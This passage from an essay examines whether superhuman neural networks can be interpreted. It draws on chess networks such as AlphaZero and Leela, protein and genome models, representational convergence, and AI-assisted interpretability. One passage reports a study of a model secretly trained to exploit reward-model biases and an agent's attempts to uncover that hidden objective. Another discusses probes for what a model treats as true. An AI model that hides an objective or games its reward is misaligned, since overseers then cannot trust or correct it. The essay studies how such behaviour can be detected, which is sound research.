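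A network may use familiar concepts faster than people can, or use more of them at once. A medical model that stored every published case could outperform any doctor while using only concepts doctors know. Its explanation would be very long, but a doctor could follow each part. Long explanations are already a problem with human-level networks.

A network may also search better than its interpreters. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them largely by rules people had written. Its programmers understood how it chose its moves.

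A network may also rely on concepts no person has. This is the only case in which superhuman ability clearly adds a new obstacle, because researchers could measure a feature perfectly and still not know what it represents. Schut and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, but it doesn't by itself show that AlphaGo had a new concept, because a program can also find a surprising move by searching further ahead.

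### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described how Olah expected interpretability to change as networks improve. Hubinger stressed that this was his own interpretation.

Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions instead. As networks improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker vision network. He expected networks to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached about human level. Beyond that, he expected them to move towards concepts that were still crisp but "quite alien".

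If Olah was right, premise 4 is true of superhuman networks, but some of today's networks are hard to interpret because they are too weak.

Later evidence gives little support to the idea that networks become easier to interpret as they approach human level. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues compared units from nine vision networks, using the same kind of guessing task as the tests of feature visualisation, and collected well over 100,000 answers. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, from 2014, and some seemed harder, so making a network larger or more accurate doesn't make its individual units easier to interpret. Olah's curve could still be right about features, because a larger network may have clearer features but mix more of them in each unit.

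### Human concepts in a self-taught player

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so researchers can use it to test how well people can interpret a superhuman network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in the network, which had never seen a human game. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

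They defined a concept as a rule that assigns a number to a chess position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such rules and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 main blocks and at many stages of its training.

Many concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps, after which the probes improved quickly. Accuracy usually rose through the first ten blocks and then levelled off. The researchers also tested how the numbers of pieces related to v, AlphaZero's estimate of the game's outcome. They fitted

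v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c lists the difference between the players in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, w gives each type of piece a weight, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. After 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the values that chess players usually give the pieces.

This is good evidence that a network can learn human concepts without human examples. But some concepts became harder to find as AlphaZero got stronger. Stockfish's measure of threats, for example, became easier to read from the network at first and then harder. McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activity into patterns, using the kind of factorisation that Jonas and Kording had tried on their chip. Most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

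Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a different network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that chooses moves without a search program, and looked for six concepts, such as control of the centre, in four of its 18 layers. Their best method was about 80% to 85% accurate in the early layers but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15, when guessing would be 50% accurate. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

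The low scores don't show that the network's concepts are alien, because failing to find a familiar concept is not the same as finding an unfamiliar one. The last layers have to choose a move, and the network may discard information about the centre once it has used it. The network was also rated about 2,750, which is grandmaster level but not superhuman, so if its concepts are alien, they became alien earlier than Olah's curve predicts.

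Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the main pieces. The best method's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. The network also plays this variant much worse, closer to amateur level. Some of its apparently human concepts may therefore depend on familiar arrangements of pieces.

### Looking ahead inside the network

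AlphaZero normally combines a network with a search program. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the search program uses this output to explore possible continuations. People wrote the search program, so part of AlphaZero's superhuman ability comes from a procedure that is easy to explain. A network might also learn its own internal search procedure, which nobody could simply read.

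Erik Jenner, who had argued with Park about irreducibility, looked for this with several colleagues in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open successor to AlphaZero, with search switched off. The network processes each square much as a language model processes a token, so the researchers could patch activations one square at a time.

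In many difficult puzzles, Leela's first move depended unusually strongly on the activations at the square where the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, would end. Some attention heads also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela rated one continuation clearly best.

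*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports signs that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play. How it does this depends heavily on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports finding features for tactical concepts in a chess transformer, using cross-layer transcoders, which were developed for language models.

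People also look ahead in chess, so the researchers had a good idea of what to test. Nobody has extracted Leela's complete procedure, but these results suggest that search can be comprehensible even when a network learned it. They provide much less evidence about how Leela evaluates the positions it looks ahead to.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They represented each concept as a direction v in the network's activations. AlphaZero's search program gave them a preferred line of play from some position, along with worse alternatives. They looked for a direction that satisfied

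v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

at each step t, where z_t⁺ holds the activations in the preferred line and z_t⁻ those in a worse one. Such a direction might represent something AlphaZero was trying to achieve. For plans that seemed to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They also preferred directions that used few units.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers looked for an earlier copy of AlphaZero, the student, that usually chose a different move from the final version in positions illustrating the concept. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they report, the student learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

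They then compared each remaining concept with directions from human games and from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

(error using human-game directions) − (error using AlphaZero-game directions)

where an error is the squared distance between v and the closest vector that those directions can build. Suppose v is (1, 1, 2). If the human games use only the first two dimensions, the error is 2², or 4. If AlphaZero's games use only the first and third, the error is 1² = 1. The novelty score is then 3, so AlphaZero's games describe the concept better.

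But the researchers obtained both sets of directions by putting games through AlphaZero's network. The human-game directions therefore describe how AlphaZero represents positions from grandmasters' games, and grandmasters may know ideas that rarely appear in those games. So a concept with a high score may not be new to people.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

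| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing the solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. This is encouraging, but no comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and call the result a proof of concept.

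In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they would not usually combine them like this.

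This suggests that some apparently alien concepts are new combinations of familiar ones, which experts can learn from examples. It does not show that people could learn most of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers chose concepts that another AI could learn quickly and taught them to some of the best players in the world.

It is also unclear whether anyone understood these concepts in the sense interpretability researchers want. The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but the researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles for each concept had in common, and they warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

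### Models of proteins and genomes

In biology, neural networks often do tasks that people can't do at all. Nobody can read a protein's amino acid sequence and reliably judge how each possible mutation would affect the protein, but a model trained on millions of sequences can often make useful predictions.

Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein model from Meta. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as sites where proteins bind to other molecules. Among individual units, they found at most 46 clear matches per layer. Some features also pointed to probable gaps in the databases Simon and Zou used for comparison.

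Similar results were reported in 2025 for Evo 2, a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters. One feature responded both to viral DNA that had become part of a bacterium's genome and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep to recognise later infections. Biologists could make sense of this because they already knew where the short pieces come from.

But many features in such models match nothing in a database. They may represent real biology that nobody has described, accidental patterns in the data, or autoencoder errors. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a scientific model is only a hypothesis about the world, because the model may work differently from the processes that produced its data. Researchers have to test it with independent experiments or new data.

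New knowledge doesn't always require a new concept. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood relied heavily on the lengths of the DNA fragments. The link to the disease was apparently new, but length is a familiar concept. In safety work, too, a network that has learned unfamiliar facts may be easier to understand than one that represents familiar facts in an unfamiliar way.

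### Do stronger networks become more alike?

If good representations depend mostly on the world, capable networks and brains may end up with similar ones. Olah argued for this in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, saying that the same features and circuits often appear in vision networks with different designs and training data, and that some low-level features match findings from neuroscience. The network CLIP, which learned to pair images with captions, had a unit that responded to pictures and drawings of Spider-Man and to his written name. Neuroscientists had found human neurons that respond similarly to the actress Halle Berry.

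In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging more generally, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared two networks by asking which items each represents as similar. If S₁ and S₂ are an item's k nearest neighbours in the two networks, the agreement for that item is

|S₁ ∩ S₂| / k

that is, the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks agreed with one another more. Better language models also agreed more with vision networks about pairs of images and captions.

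The highest agreement between language and vision networks was only about 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of ten neighbours were the same. That is far above chance, which is about 0.01 for roughly 1,000 items, but the networks could still differ a great deal.

The evidence from AlphaZero is also mixed. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs. Two assigned a probability of about 90% to one reply to a common chess opening, while the other two assigned 86% to 89% to a different reply, although many experts consider the two replies equally good. Networks can evidently become excellent players and still tend to play different moves.

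Even if strong networks converge, they need not become more like brains. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects better also tended to better predict neural activity in a late stage of the monkey's visual system. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues found that among more recent networks, the more accurate ones tended to predict this activity worse.

A larger study in 2024 by Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf found a plateau instead. They trained more than 600 vision networks under controlled conditions. As the networks grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like people's, but their predictions of neural activity stopped improving. The two studies used different networks and recordings, so it is hard to say whether there is a general decline. Neither supports the idea that better vision networks keep becoming more like brains.

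In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 vision networks and found that the more accurate ones relied less on the parts of an image that people find useful. But when they trained networks to use those parts, the networks became more like people without losing accuracy, so their accuracy did not depend on using different parts of an image than people do.

The evidence for language models is mixed as well. Richard Antonello and colleagues found in 2023 that larger language models were better at predicting the brain activity of people listening to stories, with an improvement of about 15% between models of 125 million and 30 billion parameters. But Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger models were worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word. Later work suggested that this was largely because larger models predict rare words unusually well, so a rare word that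 slows human readers down may be fairly predictable to the model.

If strong networks become less like brains, neuroscience's slow progress and its successes are both weaker evidence about superhuman networks. If the networks still resemble one another, researchers can at least reuse what they learn about one when they study the next.

### AI systems as interpreters

People may have help from capable AI systems when they interpret superhuman networks. Hubinger suggested that the decline at the end of Olah's curve might be an "artifact of using a human overseer", and that with such help interpretability might continue to improve or at least level off.

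Neuroscientists had no automated help for most of the field's history. Eileen Southgate traced the worm's neurons by hand. Software later did most of the tracing for the fly connectome, but people still spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its work. They did not have to trust the software because they could check its tracing against the original images.

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP units in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that activated a unit and wrote a short explanation. It then used that explanation to predict the unit's activations on other text. The researchers scored the explanation by how well these predictions matched the real activations. Only a little over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of a perfect 1.

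An explanation can score highly and still be wrong. Jing Huang and colleagues tested some of the most confident explanations and found that they were often wrong about when a unit would respond. When they intervened on the units, they also found little or no evidence that the units played the causal role the explanations suggested.

Other tests have used systems whose workings were already known. Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built functions that imitate parts of networks, and asked language models to work out what each function did by experimenting on it. The best system in their 2023 study could not adequately describe almost half of the functions. In 2025, Anthropic gave an AI agent the model that Marks and colleagues had secretly trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. When another system combined the findings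 of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

AI systems have improved much since these tests, so the scores probably understate what current systems could do. Automation already solves much of the problem of quantity. It may also reduce the problem of unfamiliar concepts, since an AI might recognise a concept that its human users don't. But an explanation that only another AI can use would not give people what they need according to premise 5.

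### Checking an explanation nobody can follow

People can test an AI interpreter's explanation without understanding every part of it. They can ask the interpreter to predict the result of an intervention, then run the intervention and compare. The explanation could still be wrong about rare cases that nobody tested, as a human researcher's could.

Computers can also check mathematical proofs that are too long for a person to read, as long as somebody can state precisely what the proof should establish. "This network adds any two numbers correctly" is precise enough, but most safety questions are closer to "This network is not trying to deceive anyone," which is too imprecise to prove.

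Another possibility is to look for a network's knowledge without relying on human answers. A post on the LessWrong forum, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the work by Schut and colleagues with Collin Burns's argument that such methods should scale to superhuman systems. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to find what language models treat as true by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If a probe gives them probabilities p and q, training minimises

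(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and the second penalises giving both a substantial probability. The total is 0.01 if the probe gives the statement 0.9 and its negation 0.1, and 0.25 if it gives both 0.5.

But negating a statement reverses both its truth and whether a particular person believes it. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that the probe could learn the opinion of a character mentioned in the text instead of the truth. They also proved that many unrelated features could satisfy the same formula perfectly. Separating what is true from what people believe would be especially hard in a superhuman network, because the two would differ on exactly the questions where people could not check the answer.

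Sampling helps only up to a point. Suppose an AI explains 30 million features, and people check 200 randomly chosen explanations and find no mistakes. They could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.5%, but a 1.5% error rate would mean 450,000 wrong explanations. They would also have to leave out any explanation they couldn't follow, so they would learn nothing about the features that make premise 4 a concern.
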